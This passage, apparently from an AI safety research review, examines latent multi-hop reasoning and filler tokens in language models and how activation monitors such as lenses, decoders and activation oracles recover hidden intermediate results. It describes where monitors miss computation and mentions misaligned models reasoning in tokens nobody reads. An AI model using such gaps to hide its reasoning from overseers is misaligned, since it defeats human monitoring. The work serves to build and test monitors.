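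That reader has the stronger argument. The bottom of the interval stays between 6 and 13 minutes whatever the researchers assume, so the real data support a lower limit. The top comes almost entirely from the invented scores. AISI's 30.9 minutes falls within the range, but it covers only maths, and Astra's performance varies widely by subject. On the benchmarks where a separate fit was possible, its median horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions.

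Astra improved most on tasks that seem to need several steps in sequence.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne (tracking what people believe) | 59% | 99% |
| Multi-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra made no mistakes on the 1,000-question lookup benchmark, even with ten hops, so the benchmark can no longer measure the limit of Astra's ability.

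### Invented chains

Subramani suspected that contamination explained Astra's results, so he wrote 24 new prompts to check, most of them multi-hop questions. He ran each prompt at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, for 540 samples per model. The interface reported no reasoning tokens in any sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. The shortest asks which inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, then which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The longer versions describe Belgrade as the national capital farthest down a river instead of naming it.

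| Where the question starts | Hops | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

In the table, the step from the city to the inventor counts as one hop. Subramani says Astra can handle about four or five hops when at least one fact is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

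Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could perhaps guess the inventor from that phrase and ignore the river. If Astra usually did this, its accuracy should have been the same on all four versions, but it fell as the chain got longer. Guessing the element is a bigger worry. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a random choice among six light elements would be right about 17% of the time. Astra's 20% on the longest version is therefore no evidence that it can do six hops. Also, 20 samples of one prompt are weak evidence about other six-hop questions, particularly when the model's answers hardly vary from run to run.

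These results make contamination a less likely explanation for Astra's progress in general, but they don't show that the maths problems in AISI's test were new to it.

LatentMathBench avoids recall by using randomly generated arithmetic. A typical problem gives starting values for four variables, *a* to *d*, followed by lines such as "b = b − d" and "c = d − b", and asks for the final value of one variable. The model must reply with just that number. In the original version, the problems Astra could solve half the time were about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's.

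The benchmark's author then found that Astra could predict the result of some long, simple chains without doing all the steps. Whole-number division allows such shortcuts because it often gives the same result for different numbers. For example, 5, 6 and 7 all give 1 when divided by 4 and rounded down, so a model can get the result without computing the exact earlier value. The author added two versions in which different starting values still lead to different results. One only swaps values between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, an operation on the binary digits of two numbers. All the models scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

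Even without tricks, such a problem takes fewer sequential steps than it has lines. In the published 20-line example, only 11 lines affect the answer, and the longest chain in which each line needs an earlier line's result has eight lines. A researcher who used all 20 values as ground truth would mark a monitor wrong for missing nine values the model didn't need to compute.

### Choosing questions for a monitor

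A saturated benchmark can still be good for testing a monitor, even though it no longer helps researchers compare strong models. If a model answers every question correctly, researchers have no failures to discard, though they still have to rule out shortcuts.

Longer chains also test a monitor more strictly. A two-hop question has only one intermediate, which a monitor might get right by chance or infer from the answer, while a ten-hop question has nine, which should become available in a particular order across the layers. If a monitor reported Nebraska before 37 on the Pushkin question, that order would need explaining even if both reports matched the labels. The model might have taken another route, or the monitor might have worked out the answer by itself.

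Models can follow the longest chains when the prompt contains the links, but then the prompt also contains the intermediates. A monitor that recovers the prompt from the activations could follow the links itself, even if adding 16 decoy chains means that picking one of the 17 at random would be right only 6% of the time. Questions that rely on memory don't expose their intermediates in the prompt, but the open-weights models in *ImplicitHop* mostly manage only two hops on them, perhaps three. A compromise would be to put one fact in the prompt and require the model to recall the next, so that the last intermediate appears nowhere in the text.

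A researcher also can't choose questions by converting hops into minutes of human work or layers of a model. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the chained questions that Astra gets wrong, yet Astra solves about half of the maths problems that take people half an hour. A model may be able to do many of a maths problem's calculations in parallel, while each step in a chain of facts needs the previous result. By OpenAI's account, Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, but it handled LatentMathBench problems seven times as long, and tricks account for some of that difference.

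A question in a monitoring test is therefore best described by listing the results that depend on one another and giving the tested model's accuracy on questions of that form. Time horizons are more useful for judging how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. That matters most for Astra, whose activations outside researchers can't read. OpenAI can read them, and it lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring it is investigating.

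## What filler tokens add to a single pass

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answered Greenblatt's chained questions better when counting tokens came between the question and the answer. These tokens added hundreds of positions, and a transformer computes at every position, whatever token is there. The tokens were the same every time, so they held no information about any particular question.

### More positions at the same depth

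Suppose a prompt contains the Tesla question and then a single token that asks for the answer. A model with *L* layers computes *L* residual-stream vectors at that token. If *k* filler tokens come in between, it computes

(*k* + 1) × *L*

vectors after the question. With 60 layers and 100 dots, that is 6,060 vectors instead of 60.

A dot's embedding contains nothing about Tesla, but attention heads at the dot can copy his name and the word "died" from the question. An MLP can then retrieve 86 and add it to the residual stream there, and a head at the answer position can copy it from the dot in a higher layer. Filler tokens therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, but in a standard transformer the longest chain of dependent steps is still limited to *L* layers.

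Filler tokens give a model more positions that compute in parallel, which helps with some methods but not others. One way to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is to divide 84 by 36, which leaves 12, and then 36 by 12, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 12. Extra positions don't help with this method because each division depends on the previous remainder. But 36 positions could each test a different number from 1 to 36 at the same time, and the answer position could then pick the largest one that divides both 84 and 36.

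The filler has to come after the question, because no position can use information from a later one. When Brauer and colleagues put it before the question, accuracy didn't improve.

In most experiments, researchers write the filler into the prompt, and the model processes it together with the question in one forward pass. A model can also generate the filler itself, which takes one pass per token. If it generates the same filler tokens, its activations are the same apart from rounding, because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point.

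When the model chooses the filler tokens itself, its choices can carry information. If it wrote a dot or a comma depending on what its top layers had computed, it would gain depth just as it does from written reasoning. The number of dots could carry information too. If researchers fix both the token and the count, the model can't gain depth in either of these ways. But in a looped transformer that shares its cache between loops, generating even fixed tokens one at a time can add depth.

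### Why the first tests found nothing

In 2023, the evidence suggested that language models couldn't use filler tokens. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chain of thought helps simply because the extra tokens allow more computation. They replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning with rows of ellipses on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The rows ranged in length from zero to that of the longest of 100 sampled chains of thought. Accuracy didn't rise on any benchmark, and on two it fell slightly as the rows got longer, perhaps because long rows of ellipses are rare in training text.

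Most of these benchmarks were weak tests of whether dots help. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but it added less than five percentage points on six of the others and lowered accuracy on the last. Where written reasoning barely helps, there is little reason to expect dots to help. The AQuA result is more informative, and there the model seems to have made no use of the extra positions.

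Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether transformers were unable to use filler or had just never learned to. Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model *n* short lists of digits, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and asks whether three different ones add up to zero in every place, counting modulo 10:

∃*i* ∃*j* ∃*k*: *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ + *x*ₖ = 0 (mod 10).

For example, (1, 0), (7, 3) and (2, 7) add up to (10, 10), which counts as (0, 0). With 12 lists, there are 220 sets of three to check. A layer of attention compares positions only in pairs, so the task gets hard for a small model as *n* grows. With filler, each dot can store the sum of one pair, such as (8, 3) for (1, 0) and (7, 3). In the next layer, it can check for a list that brings the total to (0, 0), here (2, 7). All the dots can do this in parallel, and the answer position then checks whether any of them found a match.

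Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters on this task. With six lists, the models solved it with or without dots. With 12 lists, accuracy was 100% with dots. Without dots it was 66%, which was close to guessing, even though those models had trained for five times as many steps. The researchers then froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots, so the earlier layers had stored useful information at the dot positions.

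The models learned to use the dots only with special training data. Half of their examples contained written reasoning that listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order, so that a dot could replace a written token. Models trained only on examples with dots did no better than models without filler. In another experiment, later steps of the written reasoning depended on the results of earlier ones. After that training, eight of nine models failed to use the dots, and the ninth hardly needed them. Most ordinary written reasoning has this kind of dependence, so Pfau and colleagues thought current language models were unlikely to benefit from filler, though they left open that larger ones might.

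They also showed that the benefit is limited, because a transformer with filler tokens stays within TC⁰ as long as the number of those tokens grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

### What recent models gain

GPT-4 was already a partial exception. In 2023, filler raised its accuracy on school maths word problems by about 10 percentage points but did not clearly help on three other maths tasks. Greenblatt contradicted the general finding in December 2025, when he reported that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on maths problems from 45% to 51%. He gave the model no special training, though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its training data included examples like Pfau and colleagues'.

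Filler also helped with chains of facts in his two-hop and three-hop tests. It raised Gemini's success rate from 20% to 80% on the element question that combines Euler's age at death with the number of faces on a cube. When Gemini only had to add the numbers from two facts, filler raised its accuracy from 86.7% to 89.0%, though there was less room to improve.

These gains are surprising if filler adds no depth, because chaining facts is a serial task. But the model may fail more because it retrieves facts too late than because it has too few layers. Several filler positions could recall Tesla's age in parallel, and the answer position could then read the result instead of also having to do the recall itself. Filler would then help the model use the depth it already has. This explanation is a guess, and the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

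Repeating the question works about as well as counting. A repeat adds positions too, but it also lets the model use the whole question while processing its opening words again. When the model first processes the words "What element", it hasn't reached Tesla's name, so it has no information about whose age the question concerns. At the second copy of those words, it can attend to the name in the first copy of the question. With five copies of each question and no worked examples, Opus 4.5's accuracy at adding two facts rose from 64.7% to 84.7%, nearly the 85.7% it reached with both repeats and ten worked examples. Greenblatt says he doesn't know why repeats can stand in for examples. When he also gave Opus 4.5 a table of possible facts for each hop, along with repeats, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of those with four hops.

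GPT-6 Astra was run on the *Think Fast* benchmarks with counting tokens added to some of the prompts. The table shows the resulting change in score, in percentage points, after a correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | No filler | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
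| Multi-hop lookup | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheming questions with numeric answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 |

On competition maths, 500 filler tokens closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score, and 1,000 did no better. Astra already scored close to the maximum on the lookup, causal-reasoning and belief-tracking benchmarks, so filler had no room to help there. These results therefore don't show whether filler would let Astra follow longer chains.

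It is hard to attribute the drop on the scheming questions to the filler tokens themselves. The drop was largest with ten tokens, and with 500 it was small enough to be due to chance. To add filler, the researchers also added a line to the question and a sentence to the system prompt, which may have affected how Astra interpreted the task. The benchmark has only 106 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the smallest loss in the 95% interval for ten tokens is still 6.6 points.

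### Gains that don't depend on reading the question

A change in the prompt can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to extra computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) compared 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers, and evaluated 13 models in all. The models did four-digit multiplication, evaluated nested arithmetic and counted the variables in a short program, with 1,000 problems per task. The largest gain was 13 percentage points. With so many comparisons, the largest gain is bound to be partly due to luck, and the researchers put more weight on effects that recurred across settings.

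Different fillers had very different effects, and the same filler could help in one setting and hurt in another. For Qwen3-235B, an open-weights model, the fillers that hurt multiplication most without worked examples helped most when there were five or ten. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered 90.6% of the multiplication problems correctly without filler. With lists of words as filler, its accuracy fell to almost zero because it wrote long outputs instead of short answers.

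Filler tokens still improved accuracy on multiplication without worked examples when their positions were blocked from attending to any earlier text. Those positions had no access to the question and couldn't compute anything specific to it, so in this case filler must have helped in another way. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that it may redistribute attention or shift the positions of other tokens. Higher accuracy with filler alone therefore doesn't show that the model worked anything out at the filler positions.

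Other experiments by the same group suggest that the model uses filler tokens for computation. On the variable-counting task, animal names helped Qwen3-235B much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Copying the activations at the animal names in layers 0 to 30 into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference in performance, but copying a single position wasn't enough. The researchers also trained probes to predict the correct answer from activations averaged over the filler. From layer 15 onwards, the probes did better with animal names than with Fibonacci numbers or no filler. But the early layers might steer later computation without holding an intermediate result, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

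### Four tasks with known intermediates

To see what a model computes over filler tokens, researchers need tasks whose intermediate results they already know. Brauer and colleagues built four such tasks and tested them on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, an open-weights model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Task | Example | Intermediate | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
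| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | last letter of the capital of Haryana | Chandigarh | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The percentages give accuracy without filler and with the best filler. Kimi got easier equations than DeepSeek, so those two rows aren't comparable. The equations used nonsense variable names and random numbers, with some irrelevant definitions mixed in, so the model had no facts to recall.

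Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped by similar amounts, while scrambled versions of the numbers and letters did about 10 points worse on the first task. As the filler got longer, accuracy rose, levelled off and eventually fell. DeepSeek's small gain on two-fact sums was the net result of larger changes in both directions. In one condition, filler changed 135 of 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right, so it must also have made many right answers wrong. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

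Pfau and colleagues expected integer addition to be too simple for large models to gain from filler. DeepSeek's 18-point improvement on the first task goes against that, although that task also requires recalling a fact before adding.

The researchers repeated two of the tasks with Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained to reason in writing. With that reasoning suppressed, filler supplied by the researchers raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on two-fact sums and from 31% to 46% on equations. They then asked K2.5 to produce the filler itself. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts (71%). In most of the others it skipped the dots and answered at once, and in about 1% it reasoned in words. Among the attempts that followed the format, accuracy on the equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Discarding the other attempts can bias this comparison,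 but the gains are close to those from the researchers' filler.

### From the question to the filler to the answer

Without filler, DeepSeek's attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. When the researchers added filler, it fell to 3–4% in that layer, while attention to the filler was 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. In both cases, most of the answer position's attention, 70% to 90%, went to the system prompt and the worked examples. The filler positions attended to the question and to earlier filler, so information could pass from the question to the dots and from the dots to the answer.

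Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to check what the model represented along this route. For 244 two-fact sums that DeepSeek had answered correctly with ten dots, they measured how often the top-ranked number at each layer and position exactly matched the first addend, the second addend or the sum. Matches for the first addend peaked at the word "Filler", which labels the row of dots, with 78.7% at layer 50. Matches for the second peaked at one of the dots, with 57.8% at layer 51, and matches for the sum peaked at the answer position, with 88.5% at layer 59. The Jacobian lens gave nearly the same figures, with the same peaks.

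The two addends peaked at different positions but almost the same depth, as one would expect if the model looked them up in parallel. The sum, which depends on both, peaked eight layers higher. Without filler, the addends were weaker and didn't separate this way.

When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, both addends were still present inside the model, but the sum was missing. That is partly to be expected when the answer is wrong, but the addends show that the model had recalled both facts and then failed to add them. On questions about capital cities, by contrast, the researchers found the city less often when the answer was wrong, so in some cases the model had failed to recall it.

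On the equations, filler seemed to spread the model's ordinary single pass over more positions. With 25 dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth as at the answer position without filler, but they were distributed along the dots. This looked less like written reasoning, where the values follow the text. The comparison again rests on averages for a single task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that the model uses a different algorithm in each case. The result fits the idea that filler adds positions without adding serial steps.

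### Swapping the filler between questions

A value can be readable at a position that the model ignores, so the researchers tested whether the filler mattered by copying KV-cache entries from one run to another. For example, the answer to "Mozart's age at death plus 93" is 128, and the answer to "Tesla's age at death plus 93" is 179. They would run both questions, replace the stored keys and values at the dots in the Mozart run with those from the Tesla run, and leave everything else unchanged. If the dots carry Tesla's age, 179 should become more likely in the Mozart run.

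Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from a typical rank of 96 to 11 among the model's possible next tokens.

The model switched to that answer outright in 13% of cases, and in 22% of those where it had answered the Tesla-type question correctly and the Mozart-type question incorrectly. On 409 pairs of equation problems, the rank went from 236 to 15. The transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of these cases, but the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4%.

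The filler therefore influences the answer but usually doesn't determine it. One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend to the original question, so it receives conflicting information after a transplant.

A finer version of the experiment tested whether the positions identified by the logit lens were the ones that affected the answer. The researchers used two-fact sums with 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions including labels, and paired questions that differed only in the first addend. Transplanting all 53 positions raised the other question's answer by 70 ranks. Transplanting only the 12 where the lens had detected the first addend raised it by 65, while transplanting the remaining 41 raised it by 12 and never fully switched the answer. For the second addend, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect. These results are the study's best evidence that the lens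 detected values the model used.

### Decoding the dots without labels

The maps of layers and positions depend on knowing the right values in advance. Brauer and colleagues also built a decoder that doesn't. For each example *e*, it applies the logit lens at every filler position *i* and at each layer *l* in the upper half of the model, which gives a probability *p*ₑ(*t*, *l*, *i*) for every token *t*. It then subtracts the average over all examples, *p̄*, and adds up what is left:

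score(*t*) = Σ over *l* and *i* of [*p*ₑ(*t*, *l*, *i*) − *p̄*(*t*, *l*, *i*)].

The subtraction removes tokens that appear on every question, such as formatting tokens. The decoder keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens and passes them to a language model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6). The judge guesses what the original model was thinking about, without access to the question or the answer.

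For cases the model answered correctly, the table shows how often the correct intermediate was among the top two tokens or the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact sums, both addends had to be among them.

| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
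| Letter, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

Recovery was 82% to 94% with the better judge, compared with 35% to 85% without one. When the researchers gave the judge a token list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1%, so it wasn't just guessing common answers.

The researchers ran two further controls on the two-fact sums to test where the judge's advantage came from. When they removed everything except numbers from the list, Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy fell to 39.2% on DeepSeek and 28.2% on Kimi. They conclude that the judge picks out candidates already on the list rather than generating them.

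That seems right for most cases but not all. In one published list, the tokens include the Chinese word for boron, "Np" (neptunium), and the two elements' atomic numbers, "5" and "93". A judge that sees the names can tell which numbers matter, and the 39.2% suggests that it can sometimes supply the numbers itself. The names come from the question, so this is a mild form of the text inversion that affects activation oracles.

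The equations are better evidence because they give the judge nothing to look up. The decoder's top two tokens included the unstated middle value, 79 in the example, in 82% of cases. They included the starting value, 50, in only 2%, although that number was in the prompt. A method that mainly copied numbers from the prompt should have shown the opposite pattern.

Finding a number is still easier than telling which step it came from. When the middle value wasn't ranked first, the top number was usually the result of the next step in the calculation. Someone without the correct answers would see a list of plausible values and have to work out which step each belonged to. Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to models that aren't concealing anything and to tasks that split into clear steps, with intermediate results that can each be named in a single word or number.

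### Where a monitor should look

If a log shows only a question, some dots and an answer, the model has written no reasoning, but it may have computed an intermediate result well before the last position. In the two-fact sums, a monitor at the answer position would mostly have found the sum. It would have had to read the label and dot positions to find the two numbers being added.

The same problem can arise without deliberate filler. The first addend was clearest at a formatting label, and ordinary chat prompts also put formatting tokens between the question and the answer. Greenblatt considers his results with filler more representative of the risk from misaligned models, because a model will usually have some tokens for reasoning that nobody can read. A monitoring test therefore needs to record the exact prompt and save activations from every token after the question.

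Reading more positions makes false matches more likely. With 25 dots and 30 layers, a monitor searches 750 vectors, and the value 86 may appear in one of them by chance. Brauer and colleagues added up scores over all positions, which reduces the effect of any single false match. Scoring each example against the values from another question then shows how often the method succeeds by chance.

The choice of filler also matters because counting to 300 puts the number 86 in the prompt of every Tesla question, where a monitor could find it even if the model never recalled Tesla's age. Subtracting the average removes much of this effect, but it can also remove useful signal. On DeepSeek's two-fact sums with counting filler, the subtraction lowered Haiku's accuracy over its top ten guesses from 90.6% to 79.1%. Using dots as filler avoids the problem when the intermediate is a number.

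The simplest first test leaves out filler and uses questions that the model can answer without it. Researchers can then add filler dots to the same questions and check whether the monitor still finds the intermediate result when that result could appear at more token positions.

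## What monitors have recovered on these tasks

Researchers have tried several monitors on cases where they knew the hidden concept, including Brauer and colleagues' decoder for filler tokens. Most of the others are lenses, which turn an activation into a ranked list of words, or verbalizers, which turn it into sentences. Researchers have reported more detailed results for lenses than for verbalizers on two-hop questions.

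### From an activation to a list of words

The logit lens takes a residual-stream vector *h*ₗ from layer *l* and treats it as if the model had no layers left to run:

logit lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*ₗ)).

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and *W* is its output vocabulary matrix. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, which rank the whole vocabulary. On the Tesla question, a researcher would look for "86" near the top of this ranking in the middle layers and "radon" near the top in the late ones.

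This assumes that layer *l* represents concepts in the same directions as the last layer does, which becomes less accurate in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference with a matrix *J*ₗ:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)

Jacobian lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ)).

The derivative measures how the final-layer vector at position *t*′ changes when the layer-*l* vector at position *t* changes slightly, where *t*′ is the same position or a later one. A derivative taken on a single prompt would mix a concept's general effect with that prompt's particular use of it, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages the derivative over positions and prompts. Researchers compute the resulting matrix once per layer, and each later reading takes a single multiplication.

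An older method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output, so it is good at predicting answers but bad at showing the steps before them. On a multi-hop question with the answer "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah".

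The researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with known one-word intermediates, including multi-hop questions, arithmetic and rhymes. The Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediates on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, so next-token accuracy is a poor way to choose a lens for recovering intermediates.

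In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens mostly returns noise. The researchers don't know whether the lens fails to read the concepts in those layers or the layers contain none that the model could put into words. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entities that Biran and colleagues studied first appeared about 28% of the way through the layers. Claude models may differ, but a lens could plausibly show an intermediate well after the model has computed it.

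### Changing the spider to an ant

In the earlier example about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens showed "spider" before the model answered "8". To test whether the model used that concept, the researchers changed it. The lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction. If a vector contains an amount *a* of the "spider" direction and *b* of the "ant" direction, the swap exchanges the two amounts:

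*h*′ = *h* + (*b* − *a*)*v*_spider + (*a* − *b*)*v*_ant.

The rest of the vector stays the same. After this change at every token position, the model answered "6".

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, replacing each intermediate with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the new intermediate became the model's top answer on 54% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the test had only 50 questions, Haiku's lower figure could be due to chance.

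Swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions took effect about 17% earlier in the model than directly swapping the answers, "8" and "6", which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment, on 90 questions, identified concepts without using the lens. To represent China, for example, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. They split the result into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer on 61% of questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers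 held the lens part at its original value. So a lens can miss most of what an activation contains about China and still read the part that affects the answer.

When a task has more than one intermediate step, researchers can also check whether the steps appear in the right order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 immediately answered 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking at about layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. Patching showed that these values affected the answer at the same depths. This is only one example, but a monitor should find the same pattern on a chain like the Pushkin question.

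The same researchers also deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a band of layers. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers conclude that writing out the reasoning reduces the need to hold intermediate results internally.

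This supports testing monitors without written reasoning, but the comparison has a flaw. To avoid deleting the model's output, the researchers did not delete any word among its ten most likely next tokens. This rule protects an intermediate value that the model is about to write, but may not protect one when the model must answer immediately.

### When a correct report describes something the model didn't use

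A monitor can report a concept that is present in the model but doesn't affect its answer. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations while it processed the question. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in both kinds of task. A monitor that reported "Spanish" would therefore have been correct in both, even though only the answer about authors depended on the concept it reported.

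The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Claude can continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, the model answered "46", and a swap changed the answer to "65". In the first case, the length was in a form that the lens couldn't read.

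Numbers may be particularly hard to swap. The researchers took prompts that apply different functions to one concept, such as the capital, language and continent of France, and swapped that concept for another in the model's activations. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked badly. Either the model handles small numbers outside the part of the activation that the lens reads, or the representation of a number that it computes with doesn't match the direction for the corresponding word. A failed swap of 86 for 79 would therefore be weak evidence that the model hadn't used Tesla's age.

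### Intermediates longer than one token

All 50 intermediates in the first set of swaps were single tokens. The name "Stevie Wonder" is more than one token, so a lens with one direction per token can show only pieces of it. On a question that required photosynthesis as an intermediate, the Jacobian lens could at best show "phot".

The researchers built a template lens to address this. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The model then read the passages, and the researchers averaged its activations at the point where the word would come next. They adjusted this average for what the other words' activations had in common, which gave them a direction for the complete word. On 126 questions with intermediates of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens got much worse as the intermediates got longer, while the template lens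 stayed about the same. But the template lens can find only words on its list, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the answer instead of the intermediate.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid the fixed list. One of their questions asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate is "black hole". Their method, Concept Lens, works in two stages:

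1. An existing lens supplies possible first tokens, such as "black". The model sees the question and one of these tokens, and completes the concept.
2. The model reads each candidate in a fixed prompt that asks it to remember the concept, followed by a neutral sentence about Paris. Activations from that sentence provide a direction for the candidate, and the method scores how well it matches the original activation.

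They tested five models on the same 2,400 questions, using the Jacobian lens and R-lens, a variant designed to work better in early layers. A result counted as a hit if the right concept ranked in the top ten, with candidates and vocabulary tokens ranked together, in at least one layer of a middle band chosen beforehand.

| Model | Concept Lens with Jacobian lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens | Jacobian version, right concept added to the candidates |
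|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 83.3% |

The last column shows that most misses occurred because the method never proposed the right concept in the first stage. The template lens had the same problem, since its list included only 25.7% of the targets.

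The first stage uses the text of the question, and given that text and the correct first token, the models produced the full concept 89.9% of the time. A model could therefore solve the riddle while proposing candidates, regardless of what it computed when it first read the question. The second stage guards against this by ignoring the probability the model assigned to each candidate. Gong and colleagues also kept the candidates fixed and swapped in the activation from a paired question about a different concept, and the ranking moved towards that other concept. This swap is a more demanding check than their random baseline, which shuffles the whole ranking and scores below 0.1%.

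They also tried swaps, and in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials the paired question's answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out. Random directions did this in at most 1.6% of trials. This criterion is looser than the one in the Claude tests, which required the new answer to rank first.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not represent the intermediate that a question implies. They scored every model on every question, so some of the misses may be cases where the model did not represent the intermediate.

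### Asking questions about an activation

A lens gives the same kind of list whatever the researcher wants to know. Activation oracles let the researcher ask a question. *Activation Oracles* describes the steps. The researcher first runs the model under study and saves its activations from one layer. The oracle then gets a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved vector, and a question such as "Which number does this represent?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved vector *v*ᵢ to the oracle's own vector *h*ᵢ at the matching placeholder:

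*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + ‖*h*ᵢ‖ · *v*ᵢ / ‖*v*ᵢ‖.

The division and multiplication give the saved vector the same length as the one already there. The oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, then writes an answer.

Training uses activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, but the tests use only those from 50%. That may be too early for some intermediates. In the arithmetic example, Opus 4.5's first intermediate didn't top the lens ranking until about 71% of the model's depth.

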